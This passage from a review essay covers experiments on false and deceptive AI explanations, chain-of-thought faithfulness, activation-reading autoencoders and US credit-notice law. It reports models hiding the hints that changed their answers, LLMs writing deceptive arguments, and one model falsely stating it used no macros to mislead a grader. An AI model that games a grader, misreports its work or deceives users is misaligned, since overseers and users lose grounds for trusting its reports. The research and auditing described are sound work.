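| The AI, not the expert | 56% | 40% |
| The expert, not the AI | 29% | 57% |
| The AI, not the non-expert | 91% | 65% |
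| The non-expert, not the AI | 4% | 6% |

Contradictory pictures made both groups less willing to accept good advice, although the evidence for experts is weak (*p* = 0.10). They also helped experts resist bad advice, and that effect was much clearer. Experts who saw three matching pictures of the wrong species abandoned a right answer in 71% of cases. The last row is not very informative, because non-experts who saw pictures had identified only about 8% of the birds on their own and so had few right answers to abandon.

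The experts treated a contradiction as a warning, but in this experiment it didn't indicate whether the advice was wrong, because the researchers had made contradictions equally common with right and wrong advice. Whether the experts' reaction would help elsewhere depends on how often the AI is wrong. In 200 cases, 100 where only the AI was right and 100 where only the expert was, experts would end up right in 97 with contradictory pictures and 85 with matching ones.

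The result reverses when the AI is more accurate. The AI in this study correctly identified about 86% of the images from which the researchers made their selection. Suppose experts use it on 1,000 birds and would identify half of them correctly on their own, regardless of whether the AI is right. Only the AI would be right on 430 birds, and only the expert on 70. At the rates in the table, experts would correctly identify about 261 of these 500 birds with matching pictures and 212 with contradictory ones, or 49 fewer, because they would distrust the contradictory explanations.

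The other participants read short descriptions. In one false description, the Cerulean Warbler had a grey head, which the species does not have. These explanations were false about the birds, and people reacted to them much less. Non-experts switched to correct advice in 89% of cases with a true description and 86% with a false one. Experts kept a correct answer despite wrong advice in 49% of cases with a true description and 40% with a false one, but this difference could be due to chance. Many of the descriptions were general enough to fit several species, so a false detail did not stand out.

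Morrison and colleagues also varied the tone of the explanations. In some, the bird was "definitely" a certain species, while in others it "might be". The tone made no detectable difference to whether people relied on the AI, even though many participants said that the wording should reflect the AI's confidence.

*Imperfections of XAI* (Spitzer, Morrison and colleagues, 2025) appears to reanalyse the same 136 people rather than report a second experiment, since the numbers of experts and non-experts in each condition are identical. It reports that non-experts' final accuracy was 49% with matching pictures and 37% with contradictory ones, and 49% with true descriptions and 43% with false ones. The 2023 paper has the figures for pictures and descriptions the other way round, but the group sizes fit the later version. Across all participants, however, the correctness of the explanation had no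 significant effect on final accuracy.

The 2025 article adds a test of whether people who prefer words react differently from people who prefer images. Among those who read descriptions, accuracy fell most for people with a verbal style, from 63.5% with true descriptions to 51.0% with false ones. But they had also done worse on the second set of birds before they saw any explanation, with 35.4% right compared with 43.8% on the first. Harder photographs could therefore account for 8.3 points of the 12.5-point drop. The researchers divided 69 people into four styles and tested 18 hypotheses, so some patterns would probably appear by chance. It is too early for developers to match explanations to cognitive styles on this evidence.

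### Wrong advice with a persuasive explanation

The experts who gave up right answers after seeing three matching pictures had been shown an explanation that made bad advice look better. A language model can write such an explanation for any claim.

Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025), in *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, showed 589 people 20 statements each, either news headlines or trivia, some true and some false. Participants rated each statement from "definitely false" to "definitely true", saw feedback from an AI, and could then change their rating. Some participants saw only a verdict of true or false, while others also saw an explanation. Everyone received a mixture of honest and deceptive feedback. A deceptive explanation argued that a true statement was false or that a false one was true, so both the advice and the explanation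 made false claims about the world.

Danry and colleagues found that wrong verdicts with deceptive explanations strengthened belief in false headlines and weakened belief in true ones more than wrong verdicts without explanations did. Because the verdicts were equally wrong in both conditions, this comparison isolates the effect of the explanation. They also found that deceptive explanations changed people's beliefs more than honest ones did.

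An honest explanation can only slightly strengthen someone's existing belief in a true headline, but a deceptive one can weaken it a lot. If people start out closer to the truth than to falsehood, deceptive explanations can therefore change beliefs more, even if lies are not more convincing than the truth in general.

A tendency to question first intuitions did not reliably protect people from the deception, nor did lower trust in AI. The deception was weaker when an explanation's conclusion did not follow from its reasons, because participants found such explanations less credible.

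The paper's example of a false headline is that vaccine production is the leading cause of the climate crisis. Here are two invented arguments for it:

- "Vaccine production emits more greenhouse gas than any other activity. Whatever emits the most is the leading cause of the crisis."
- "Vaccine production involves freeze-drying. Freeze-drying uses energy."

The first argument is logically valid, but its first sentence is false, and to reject it the reader has to know or look up how much vaccine factories emit. The second contains only true sentences, but they do not support the headline, which a careful reader can see without knowing anything about vaccines. Danry and colleagues recommend teaching people to recognise invalid arguments. This would help against the second kind of deception but not against valid arguments from false premises, which a language model can easily produce.

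### False accounts of how the AI decided

*My, my, how can I resist you?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2023) tested explanations that were false about the model, whereas all the verbal explanations so far were false about the world. Eighty people listened to short clips of ten old Eurovision Song Contest entries, read the lyrics, and guessed whether each song had come first or last. They then saw the predictions of an AI that had supposedly learned from artists, countries and lyrics, and could change their answers.

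No AI made the predictions. A program chose them so that exactly half were right. Half of the participants also received what Spillner and colleagues call bogus explanations. For each one, the researchers picked a line of the lyrics at random and asked ChatGPT to explain the prediction as if that line had influenced it most. One explanation was that an Austrian song would win because a line about leaving a stifling life behind would appeal to many people.

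People who read the bogus explanations were less likely to follow the AI's suggestions than people in the other group, and they judged its performance more harshly. Yet they reported trusting it more.

The group given explanations may have overruled the AI more often because its members were better at the task or more careful, so the result does not show that they saw through the explanations. Before anyone saw a prediction, this group had already guessed 70% of the songs correctly, compared with 63% in the other group, and had taken longer. The trust result is also weak, because only 31 of the 80 participants completed that questionnaire.

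The AI was right only half the time, which is no better than guessing, so following it less did no harm. Neither group's accuracy changed significantly after seeing the predictions. The study therefore shows that a plausible but unfaithful explanation does not always increase reliance, but it cannot show how such an explanation would affect people who have a good AI and know little about the subject.

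Cabitza and colleagues describe an experiment in which Eiband and colleagues gave people "placebic" explanations, which had the form of a justification but contained no relevant information. People trusted the system about as much as they did with real explanations.

True explanations often help less than their designers hope. In the architecture experiment, they raised accuracy by 4.6 points over the AI's answer alone, and part of that may reflect the group's head start. Chen and colleagues, cited by Spillner and colleagues, point to many recent studies in which people working with an AI did no better than the AI alone, and explanations improved people's performance slightly or not at all. When a true explanation helps little, replacing it with a false one cannot make people's decisions much worse unless the false one misleads them.

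### When people notice

The experiments differ in how hard it was to find the fault.

| Experiment | What was wrong | What a reader needed in order to notice |
|---|---|---|
| Morrison and colleagues, pictures | The birds were of another species | A look at the three pictures |
| Cabitza and colleagues | The reason did not fit the puzzle | Some work on the puzzle |
| Spitzer and colleagues | The features belonged to another style | The reference sheet |
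| Morrison and colleagues, descriptions | The species lacks that marking | A field guide, or a good memory |
| Danry and colleagues | The facts were false, or the conclusion did not follow | Another source for the facts, careful reading for the logic |
| Spillner and colleagues | The stated line of lyrics played no part | Access to the AI |

People reacted most clearly to faults they could see in front of them. Contradictory pictures changed experts' decisions, and invalid logic made deception less credible. A wrong detail about a warbler's head had little effect, even on people who knew birds. This supports Fok and Weld's argument that explanations help when people can check them. But a person who finds a fault in an explanation may also reject the advice, even if the advice is right. This makes sense only if faulty explanations come with wrong advice often enough. That was true of the irrelevant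 grounds in the example of 100 recommendations, but not of the pictures in the bird experiment.

Falsehoods about the model are the hardest to notice, because readers cannot see the model. A few of the Eurovision explanations included praise for the singer's delivery or the song's tempo, although the AI had supposedly learned only from artists, countries and lyrics. A reader who remembered this could work out that these explanations were untrue. Readers had no such clue when an explanation mentioned only the lyrics.

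Asking people whether they trust the AI will not reveal that its explanations are false either. In the architecture experiment, average trust was 48.8% with true explanations, 47.1% with false ones and 44.7% with no explanation. A hospital that surveyed its doctors could get nearly the same ratings for a tool that gave true explanations and one that gave false ones. Reports of effort may be a better sign. People who read false explanations rated the task somewhat more demanding than people who read true ones (33.6% compared with 28.3%), perhaps because they had trouble reconciling the explanation with the building.

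Knowledge of the subject only partly protects people. In the bird experiment, experts resisted wrong advice far more often than non-experts did, but they also rejected more right advice. Non-experts had little choice but to follow the AI. With its help, they went from identifying fewer than one bird in ten to more than four in ten, but they had no defence against its mistakes.

### What stays with people afterwards

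A false explanation could do lasting harm if people learn from it. The architecture experiment tested this by having participants classify the last six photographs without the AI. Spitzer and colleagues predicted that participants who had read false explanations would do worse than the others.

The results do not support that prediction. People who had seen false explanations scored 63.3%, almost the same as the 65.4% of people who had seen only answers. They scored 9.2 points lower than the group with true explanations, but the difference was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Most of that gap existed at the start, and from the first test to the last, the group with false explanations improved by 11.2 points and the group with true explanations by 13.7. People who read false explanations apparently still learned something from the twelve correct answers they saw.

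Spitzer and colleagues nevertheless conclude that false explanations impair people's ability to do the task alone, because performance fell sharply when the AI was taken away. But it fell almost as much for people who had received no explanations, so the drop mostly shows how much everyone had relied on the AI's answers.

The evidence that false explanations harmed people's understanding is stronger. At the end, participants described each style in their own words, and a language model graded the descriptions for correctness. Its grades agreed well with those of two human graders. The average score was 54.6% after false explanations, 60.0% after true ones and 62.4% after answers alone. Only the difference between false explanations and answers alone was significant. The false-explanation group also scored slightly below the people who had never had an AI (57.2%), but that difference could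 be due to chance.

People who had read false explanations could sort buildings about as well as people who had seen only answers, but they were worse at saying what made a building Art Deco. In philosophers' terms, the false explanations damaged understanding of the subject but left functional understanding largely intact. People who had read true explanations described the styles no better than those who had seen only answers, so the experiment gives more reason to avoid false explanations than to add true ones.

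We don't know how long the damage lasts, because none of these experiments with false explanations tested participants again later. Danry and colleagues measured beliefs immediately after people read the AI's feedback, in an experiment that took about 15 minutes. Spitzer and colleagues cite earlier psychological research which found that false information can keep affecting people's reasoning after someone has corrected it. Each participant in the architecture study also saw only true or only false explanations, whereas users of a real system will usually see a mixture and may learn to be careful.

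For a hospital that trains junior doctors with an AI, the most worrying result is that the damage did not show up clearly in the participants' answers. A supervisor who checked only whether a trainee diagnosed correctly could miss it. To find it, she would have to ask for the trainee's reasons and know enough medicine to tell whether they were true.

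## When language models explain themselves

People now ask language models to explain their answers, much as a supervisor might ask a trainee why they chose a treatment. Some models write their reasons after the answer, while others first write out their reasoning, which researchers call a *chain of thought*. Companies train *reasoning models* to write long chains of thought, which the user may never see.

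Both kinds of text are self-explanations, and the model produces them the way it produces any answer, by choosing one likely word after another. Sarkar (2024), in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, points out that a model asked to explain an answer runs again. During this second run, it cannot look up the weights, training data or internal activity that produced the first answer. Language models have learned from vast numbers of human explanations, so their explanations usually read well whether or not they match what the models did.

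### A right answer with the wrong reason

Suppose a doctor asks a language model which treatment to give first to a patient whose potassium is dangerously high and whose heartbeat is becoming abnormal. The model answers "insulin with glucose". She asks again in a new conversation and adds, "The professor thinks it should be calcium." The model now answers "calcium", which is right, and explains, "Calcium protects the heart within minutes by stabilising its muscle cells. Insulin takes longer to bring the potassium down."

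This physiology is sound, but the model had it available the first time and chose insulin, so the professor's remark changed its answer. If the doctor writes that the professor prefers dialysis, the model might answer "dialysis" and explain that dialysis, unlike calcium and insulin, removes potassium from the body. That is also true, but dialysis takes too long to arrange to be the first treatment.

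Both explanations are factually correct but unfaithful, and a reader can't tell from the wording that they are unfaithful. A doctor who only has to choose a treatment can check the argument for calcium and act on it. But if she is deciding whether to rely on the model tomorrow, when no professor has given an opinion, the explanation will mislead her.

### Planting a hint

Researchers test self-explanations by asking a model a question with and without a hint. They keep the cases in which the hint changed the answer and check whether the model's explanation mentions it. Turpin and colleagues introduced this method in 2023. They planted hints, such as an answer that an expert had supposedly suggested, and found that the hints shifted the models' answers without appearing in the chains of thought. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) compares chains of thought to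 people thinking aloud, which often gives some insight into their reasoning, but cites these results as a sign that the comparison has limits.

In 2025, a team at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tested two reasoning models with six kinds of hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of the cases where the hint had changed its answer, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. The chains of thought that left out the hint tended to be longer, so lack of space was not the reason. Training for more correct answers increased disclosure only a little before the improvement levelled off.

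Young repeated the experiment with 12 reasoning models with public weights, released up to early 2026. Each answered 498 multiple-choice questions without a hint and then with each of six hints that pointed to a wrong answer. In 10,276 cases, the hint changed the model's answer to the one it suggested. Young used Claude Sonnet 4 to judge whether the chain of thought in each of these cases mentioned relying on the hint, and 70% did. The rate ranged from 40% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 90% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and was not reliably higher for larger models. Young also classified the cases by searching for keywords and sending only the unclear ones to a panel of three other models.

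| What the hint told the model | Disclosed, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Disclosed, according to keywords and panel |
|---|---|---|
| It had chosen this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Tags in the question list this as the answer key | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
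| Someone got this answer from the key without permission | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The two methods disagree most about the hint that cites a professor. The keyword search counts any mention of the professor's belief as disclosure, even if the model then gives other grounds for its answer. Young's figure for DeepSeek-R1, 75%, is also nearly double the one from Anthropic's study. Young suggests that the hints were more explicit than Anthropic's, the judge was more generous, and the model may have changed between the studies. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) also finds that how a cue is delivered matters. A disclosure rate is therefore of little use for assessing a model unless it is reported with the hint and the judge that produced it.

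Users who see only the final answer learn even less. In a rougher keyword count, Young found that about 87.5% of chains of thought mentioned the hint, but only 28.6% of final answers did. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B mentioned it in 93% of its chains of thought and in none of its answers. For hints that appeal to the model's tendency to agree with people, *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) reports that DeepSeek-V3.2 left the hint out of its answer in 80 of 82 cases. Young describes this as suppression, but a final answer is usually a short summary that leaves out most of the reasoning. Either way, the doctor reads the explanation about calcium without learning about the professor.

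### Whether an omitted hint makes the explanation unfaithful

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) replies that a chain of thought that omits the hint may be incomplete rather than unfaithful. Its evidence comes from running the model several times on the same question. With more runs, it became much more likely that at least one chain of thought would mention the hint when the hint was a professor's opinion, but barely more likely when the hint was in the question's metadata. The professor's opinion may therefore have shaped the reasoning even in runs that did not mention it.

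This is useful to a researcher who can run the model many times, but a doctor usually reads one explanation. The hint is also hard to dismiss as a minor detail, because the experiment keeps only cases where it changed the answer. Meske and colleagues' standard allows an explanation to leave out secondary factors but not the decisive one.

A different objection is that a hint can change the answer by accident. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, note that even removing a comma can change a language model's output. Some of the models may have switched answers because the prompt was longer, without using what the hint said, so they had no use of the hint to disclose. With three wrong options, about a third of random switches away from the right answer would land on the one the hint suggested. Researchers could estimate how often this happens by adding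 an irrelevant sentence of the same length instead of the hint.

### Predicting the model's next answer

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) argues that hint experiments will become less useful as models improve, because a model that ignores hints gives testers nothing to measure. The paper instead uses a five-step test of whether an explanation helps an observer predict how the model will treat a similar case.

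1. The model answers a question, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explains its answer.
2. The researchers pick a similar patient from the same dataset, with at most two features changed.
3. An observer sees the first patient, the model's answer and the second patient, and predicts the model's answer for the second.
4. The observer predicts again, this time after reading the explanation.
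5. The model answers the second question, and the researchers check both predictions.

They measure how much of the possible improvement the explanation delivers:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If observers are right 75% of the time without the explanation and 82% with it, the gain is 7/25, or 28%. A gain of 100% would mean perfect prediction, and a negative gain would mean the explanations made predictions less accurate.

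Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3, on 7,000 pairs of questions about health, income, employment, marketing and moral dilemmas. Explanations helped the observers, five other language models, predict the answers of all 18 models, with gains of 11% to 37%, or about 4 to 11 percentage points of accuracy. The average gain was 43% for questions about diabetes but only 6% for moral dilemmas.

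Depending on the model, 5% to 15% of explanations led all five observers to the wrong prediction, which Mayne and colleagues call highly misleading. The rate was about 7% for the strongest models. These rates would be higher if they included explanations that misled only three or four of the observers. In one highly misleading case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car hit four men and swerving into four women. It let the car continue, citing a principle of not taking active measures, but it swerved when the researchers swapped the men and the women.

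Some failures arise because a model doesn't always answer the same question the same way, so its answers can't be predicted perfectly. Mayne and colleagues estimated that this inconsistency limits the gain to 78% for Qwen3-32B. Its explanations achieved 36%, so most of the shortfall has other causes.

We don't know whether people would benefit as much as the observers did. People draw conclusions that an explanation does not support, as Xuan and colleagues found with bar charts, and a language model may read another model's text differently than a nurse would.

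### Does helping prediction mean describing the cause?

An explanation can help an observer predict a model's answers without containing any information specific to that model. For example, an observer who reads that chest pain during exercise is a sign of heart disease might predict better simply because most models have learned the same medicine.

Mayne and colleagues tested this by replacing each self-explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer, such as Claude 4.5 instead of GPT-5. The gain fell from 35.9% to 31.7% for GPT-5 models and from 35.0% to 33.2% for Google's Gemma 3 models. Across the five model families tested, the replacement explanations produced between 88% and 95% of the original gain, although the models that wrote them had no access to the model they were explaining.

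The remaining difference was small but consistent. Mayne and colleagues take it as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves, but it could also arise without introspection. Identical twins might predict each other's choices better than a stranger could because they share the same tastes, and the model giving the explanation has the same tendencies as the model being explained. The explanation would then still carry information about the model, but it would be a good guess rather than a report based on introspection.

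The prediction test gives some evidence about causes. The researchers change the input and see what the model does, so an explanation that keeps predicting correctly has probably identified features that affect the output. It may still misdescribe the steps in between, because different steps can produce the same outputs, as they did in the two programs that looked for words A and B in different orders.

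The test also covers only the changes the researchers try. The explanation about calcium might help an observer predict what the model would recommend for a patient with slightly lower potassium, but it would not help predict what happens when the professor changes his mind. Self-explanations can therefore do well on the prediction test and badly in hint experiments, because the prediction test varies the facts of the case, while hint experiments add something that should not matter.

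### Turning a model's activity into text

Researchers can also try to read a model's reasons from its *activations*, the long lists of numbers it computes on the way to an answer. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, do this with two modified copies of the model. The first copy, the verbalizer, receives an activation *h* and describes it in English. The second, the reconstructor, sees only the English and tries to recover the original numbers, producing *ĥ*. Training adjusts both copies to bring *ĥ* closer to *h*. The usual score is

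score = 1 − (average of ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖²) / (average of ‖*h* − *h̄*‖²)

where *h̄* is the average activation. Always guessing the average scores 0, and perfect recovery scores 1. The autoencoders for three Claude models reached between 0.6 and 0.8.

The English can score well without being true or even readable. To keep it readable, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained the copies on summaries of ordinary text, then penalised the verbalizer for writing in a very different style.

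The resulting descriptions can include things that the model's own text leaves out. In one training task, Claude Mythos Preview had to write a program without macros. It used a macro anyway and added a line stating that it had used none. The verbalizer described that line as a way to mislead the grader, an aim the model never mentioned in its output.

The team tested some descriptions by changing the model's activations. Claude Opus 4.6 had to finish a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the description at the end of that line mentioned a rhyme with "rabbit". The team rewrote the description to be about a mouse, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two results to the model's activations. In about half of the attempts, the model replaced "rabbit", most often with "mouse" or "house".

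The descriptions also contain made-up details. One attributed the phrase "Wearing my white jacket" to the couplet's prompt, which doesn't contain it. A reader can catch this error by reading the prompt, but false claims about the model's reasoning are harder to check, as Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) acknowledges. The researchers therefore look for recurring themes and try to confirm them by other methods.

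### Identifying without explaining

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that the reconstruction score cannot show that a description explains anything. They imagine a description with two parts: an activation responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and the model is deciding to soften bad news. The first part may be enough for the reconstructor to find the right activation. Replacing the second part with a false purpose would change the score only to the extent that the new words led the reconstructor to different numbers. Similarly, a witness who doesn't know what a suspect did can still describe him well enough for the police to pick him out of a line-up.

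To test what an activation does, researchers have to change it and observe the result. Šekrst and Geld cite an experiment in which Claude Haiku 3.5 had to name the capital of the state that contains Dallas. When researchers replaced the internal feature for Texas with the one for California, the model answered "Sacramento" instead of "Austin". This shows that the feature played a part in the answer.

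Fraser-Taliente and colleagues could reply that they do run such tests, as with the rabbit, and that they found a weak link between the score and truth. Deleting a true claim from a description usually made the reconstruction worse than deleting a false one did, but the trend was noisy and covered only claims about the text the model was reading, not claims about its reasoning. Šekrst and Geld accept that the case studies had independent support, but object that such support is hardest to get where people most want the tool, such as when checking whether a model is hiding a goal.

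Recent experiments suggest that the problem is practical as well as philosophical. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) gave the model Qwen3-8B a series of 30 questions with the right answer marked by a black square, followed by one with a wrong answer marked. When the model got the last question wrong, they removed the misleading square to see whether its answer changed. A judge then read the autoencoder's description and decided whether the square had caused the error. The judge got better at this early in the autoencoder's training but then stopped improving, even with design changes that helped on most other tasks. The descriptions were better at revealing what the model had picked up from a text, such as the writer's native language.

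*Would this change your answer?* (2026) tested whether three tools that read activations help predict which edits to a prompt will change a model's behaviour. None led to better predictions than reading the transcript alone. The autoencoder's descriptions usually mentioned both the edited feature and the behaviour, but they explicitly stated that one caused the other for only 0.6% of the claims where the edit did change the behaviour. The doctor might read a description that mentions both the professor and the calcium and still have to guess whether they were connected.

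Explanations can become more useful while also becoming less accurate. Chen (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, found that as standard training continued, descriptions of a model's activations became better for predicting behaviour but included more unsupported details. Chen's alternative training method kept this improvement and slowed the increase in unsupported details.

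### Which decisions a self-explanation can support

Sarkar takes the strictest view, that a model's self-explanations don't explain the model at all. He calls them "exoplanations" because they come from outside the process they describe. In a well-known incident, New York lawyers submitted a brief with invented cases after one of them asked ChatGPT whether a case it had cited was real and it said yes. Sarkar wants the system to warn users that it can't explain its own behaviour, then offer arguments for and against its answer.

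On this view, the doctor may use the text about calcium to think through the treatment, checking it as she would a colleague's argument, but not to decide whether the model is trustworthy or whether the professor influenced it.

Sarkar's argument shows only that the text need not match the process, but he calls a match theoretically impossible. An account is faithful if it is accurate, however its author arrived at it. A neighbour can correctly explain why someone sold their car without seeing inside their head. The results on prediction suggest that models often do at least this well. Sarkar also wrote before reasoning models became common. In those models, the chain of thought comes before the answer and can influence it.

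Herrewijnen and colleagues think researchers should judge self-explanations partly by their *actionability*, meaning whether they help people make informed decisions and act on them. They suggest that a model could give the evidence for and against each possible diagnosis and leave the choice to the doctor. It could also put a faithful but technical explanation, such as a feature attribution, into plain language, if someone checks the wording against the original. With similar safeguards, developers could use self-explanations to find faults, and people affected by a decision could use them to contest it.

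Herrewijnen and colleagues call actionability a complement to faithfulness and write that "an unfaithful explanation cannot be safely acted upon". That requirement is right for contesting a decision or repairing a model, but too strict for the first use they propose. If the doctor can verify that calcium protects the heart, she can safely give it even though the model's real reason was the professor. But she risks being persuaded by an argument she can't verify, as many people were in Danry and colleagues' experiment.

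Mayne and colleagues defend a third position, that self-explanations are imperfect but real evidence about the model. A hospital could then use them to predict how a model will treat similar patients, or to choose which groups of patients to test before staff start using the model. For instance, if a model's explanations often mention age, the hospital could test it on pairs of patients who differ only in age. Mayne and colleagues warn that their measure is an average and may not be enough where safety depends on the worst case. They also tested models with no clear motive to mislead, so the results may not carry over to a model that gives deceptive explanations.

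Even on this third view, an explanation that mentions only physiology is weak evidence that the professor's remark had no effect. The doctor can find out more reliably by deleting the remark and asking again, preferably several times, since the answer may vary by chance.

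## Legal duties to state the real reasons

A refused loan applicant can't rerun the bank's model the way a doctor can ask a language model the same question again, so she depends on the law to make the bank give its real reasons. American and European rules both require this, but they differ on what the reasons must describe and how much detail the applicant gets.

### The American notice

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids American lenders from discriminating on grounds such as race, sex, age and marital status. Under amendments from 1976, a lender that refuses credit must send the applicant an *adverse action notice* that gives the principal reasons or explains how to obtain them. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal agency, implements the act through Regulation B.

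The CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, the official interpretation of the notice rule, requires the reasons to "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". The reasons must therefore be faithful, but they don't have to be plausible. A lender must disclose a factor such as "age of automobile" even if the applicant can't see what it has to do with repaying a loan. The lender also doesn't have to show that old cars cause people to default.

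The notice can be very short. A lender must give every principal reason, but it need not describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant. It can write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". The CFPB sets no fixed number of reasons but considers more than four unlikely to help. An American bank could therefore explain a refusal with the words "income" and "missed payments", without saying what income would have been enough.

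The reasons must also match the whole decision, including any part made by a person. Suppose a model passes an applicant, but a loan officer then reviews her file and refuses her because she has just changed jobs. The stated reasons must come from the officer's review, even if the model considered the same factors. Software that explains only the model's score would therefore give the wrong reasons, even if it explained the score perfectly.

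### Two purposes, different truths

The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), which applied the notice duty to complex algorithms, describes two purposes for that duty. One is to discourage discrimination, on the theory that lenders will be less willing to discriminate if they must explain their decisions. The other is to inform applicants, so that they can improve their credit or correct a mistake. The legislative history quoted in Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act* gives examples of useful reasons, including a short residence in the area and a recent change of job.

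These purposes can require the lender to disclose different facts. The imagined bank tells a refused woman how to qualify, but not that it would have approved her if she were a man. Its letter serves the second purpose because the advice is accurate, but it defeats the first because the bank never has to admit what it did. Regulation B requires the bank to tell her if her sex was a principal reason for the refusal.

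Deterrence also depends on someone being able to detect a false notice. An applicant whose notice gives "income" as the reason cannot tell whether the model used her marital status, and a lender that discriminates on purpose may be willing to lie about it. The circular cites court opinions and a 1976 Senate report to support the deterrence theory, but no evidence of how lenders behave.

### What changed in 2025 and 2026

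According to the 2022 circular, lenders may not use an algorithm too complex for them to give specific and accurate reasons for its decisions. The CFPB withdrew this circular and a related one from 2023 on 12 May 2025, along with 65 other guidance documents. The SBA Office of Advocacy's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions* (2025) notes that the withdrawal is not necessarily final. The consumer law organisation NCLC writes in *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025) that the CFPB did not question the content of any of the documents.

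The withdrawal removed the CFPB's statement that complexity is no excuse, but it left in place the act and the official interpretation of the notice rule, on which the CFPB had based that statement.

The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) changed other parts of the regulation but not the section on notices, and one of its revised comments repeats that lenders must send these notices. The rule took effect on 21 July 2026, according to the congressional auditor GAO.

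However, the 2026 rule limits what an applicant can do with a true notice. It removes Regulation B's "effects test", under which a lender could be liable for using a neutral-looking factor that disproportionately harmed one group if the lender could not justify it. Using such a factor now breaks the regulation only if the lender designed or applied it as a proxy, intending to favour or disadvantage people with a protected characteristic. If a notice gives "postcode" as the reason, the applicant learns which factor influenced the model, but to prove a breach she would also need evidence of why the lender used postcode.

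The National Fair Housing Alliance and three other organisations sued the CFPB over the rule in May 2026. They did not ask the court to suspend the rule during the case, and the two sides will file arguments until 12 January 2027 (Consumer Finance Monitor, 2026).

### How a bank's researchers would choose the reasons

A lender that uses a complex model still has to decide which factors were the principal reasons. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* examines a five-step procedure that Nair and colleagues at the American bank Wells Fargo proposed. The bank later filed a patent application for it.

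1. Group related features into factors that a letter can name. For example, several measures of late payment might become "delinquency".
2. Choose a reference profile that the model would approve.
3. Calculate the gap between the applicant's score and the reference score. The score is ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the predicted probability of default, so a higher score is worse.
4. Divide the gap among the factors with a version of SHAP that starts from the reference profile and switches the factors one at a time to the applicant's values.
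5. Name the factors with the largest shares.

Shanklin and colleagues test the procedure on an example with four factors. A short credit history and heavy use of existing credit together add 4 to the score, but neither adds anything alone. Past delinquency adds 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5, which makes the gap 9.5.

Whichever of the two interacting factors switches second gets the full 4 points. Each comes second in half of the orders, so each gets a share of 2 points. If the notice gives two reasons, they will be delinquency and inquiries.

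Suppose the reference score is −8 and the lender refuses anyone who scores above −2, a 12% risk of default. One applicant scores 1.5, an 82% risk. The table shows what would happen if each factor alone returned to its reference value.

| Factor corrected | Share of the gap | New score | Predicted risk | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delinquency | 3 | −1.5 | 18% | Refuse |
| Inquiries | 2.5 | −1 | 27% | Refuse |
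| Use of credit | 2 | −2.5 | 8% | Approve |
| Length of history | 2 | −2.5 | 8% | Approve |

Correcting just one of the two factors the notice lists would not get her the loan, but correcting just one of the two it omits would. If her credit file overstates how much credit she uses, fixing that one entry would get her approved, but the notice gives her no reason to check it.

Ranking factors by what correcting each one alone would achieve doesn't work in every case. If either of two bad factors is enough to cause a 4-point penalty, correcting only one changes nothing, just as deleting one word changed nothing in the A-or-B model, so both would rank as having no effect. The Wells Fargo procedure would assign 2 points to each.

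### Which of these choices the law supports

Shanklin and colleagues argue that the law favours a reference profile close to the pass mark, because a notice should explain why the lender refused the applicant instead of approving her, and show where she fell short. The official interpretation also accepts a method that compares applicants with people who scored at or slightly above the pass mark. The Wells Fargo procedure allows such a reference, but Nair and colleagues illustrate it with a stronger profile, at a favourable 75th percentile on every predictor.

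The CFPB also accepts a comparison with the average of all applicants, which can produce a different reason. Suppose a lender adds up points and passes applicants who score at least 90.

| Factor | Applicant | Average of those who barely passed | Average of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 20 | 30 | 45 |
| Missed payments | 15 | 32 | 36 |
| Time in job | 25 | 28 | 29 |
| Total | 60 | 90 | 110 |

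She did worst on missed payments when compared with people who barely passed (17 points behind), but worst on income when compared with everyone (25 points behind). A lender that gave only one reason could use either method, although she would learn more from the first about what she needs to pass. Shanklin and colleagues therefore have a good argument based on the purpose of the notice, but the regulation doesn't require lenders to follow it.

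The law gives even less guidance on factors that work together. Dividing a joint effect among them avoids counting it twice, which is one reason the bank's researchers chose this method. But a notice does not have to state how much each factor mattered, so the official interpretation does not make the size of a factor's share the test of a principal reason. The educational purpose is a reason against using the method in the four-factor example, because the notice leaves out the most useful corrections.

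Shanklin and colleagues do not propose a replacement rule. In their example, the lender could name all four factors and stay within the number of reasons the CFPB considers helpful. If the model had thirty factors, the lender would have to choose which ones to name to stay within that number, and two lenders could choose differently without either stating a falsehood.

### The European right to an explanation

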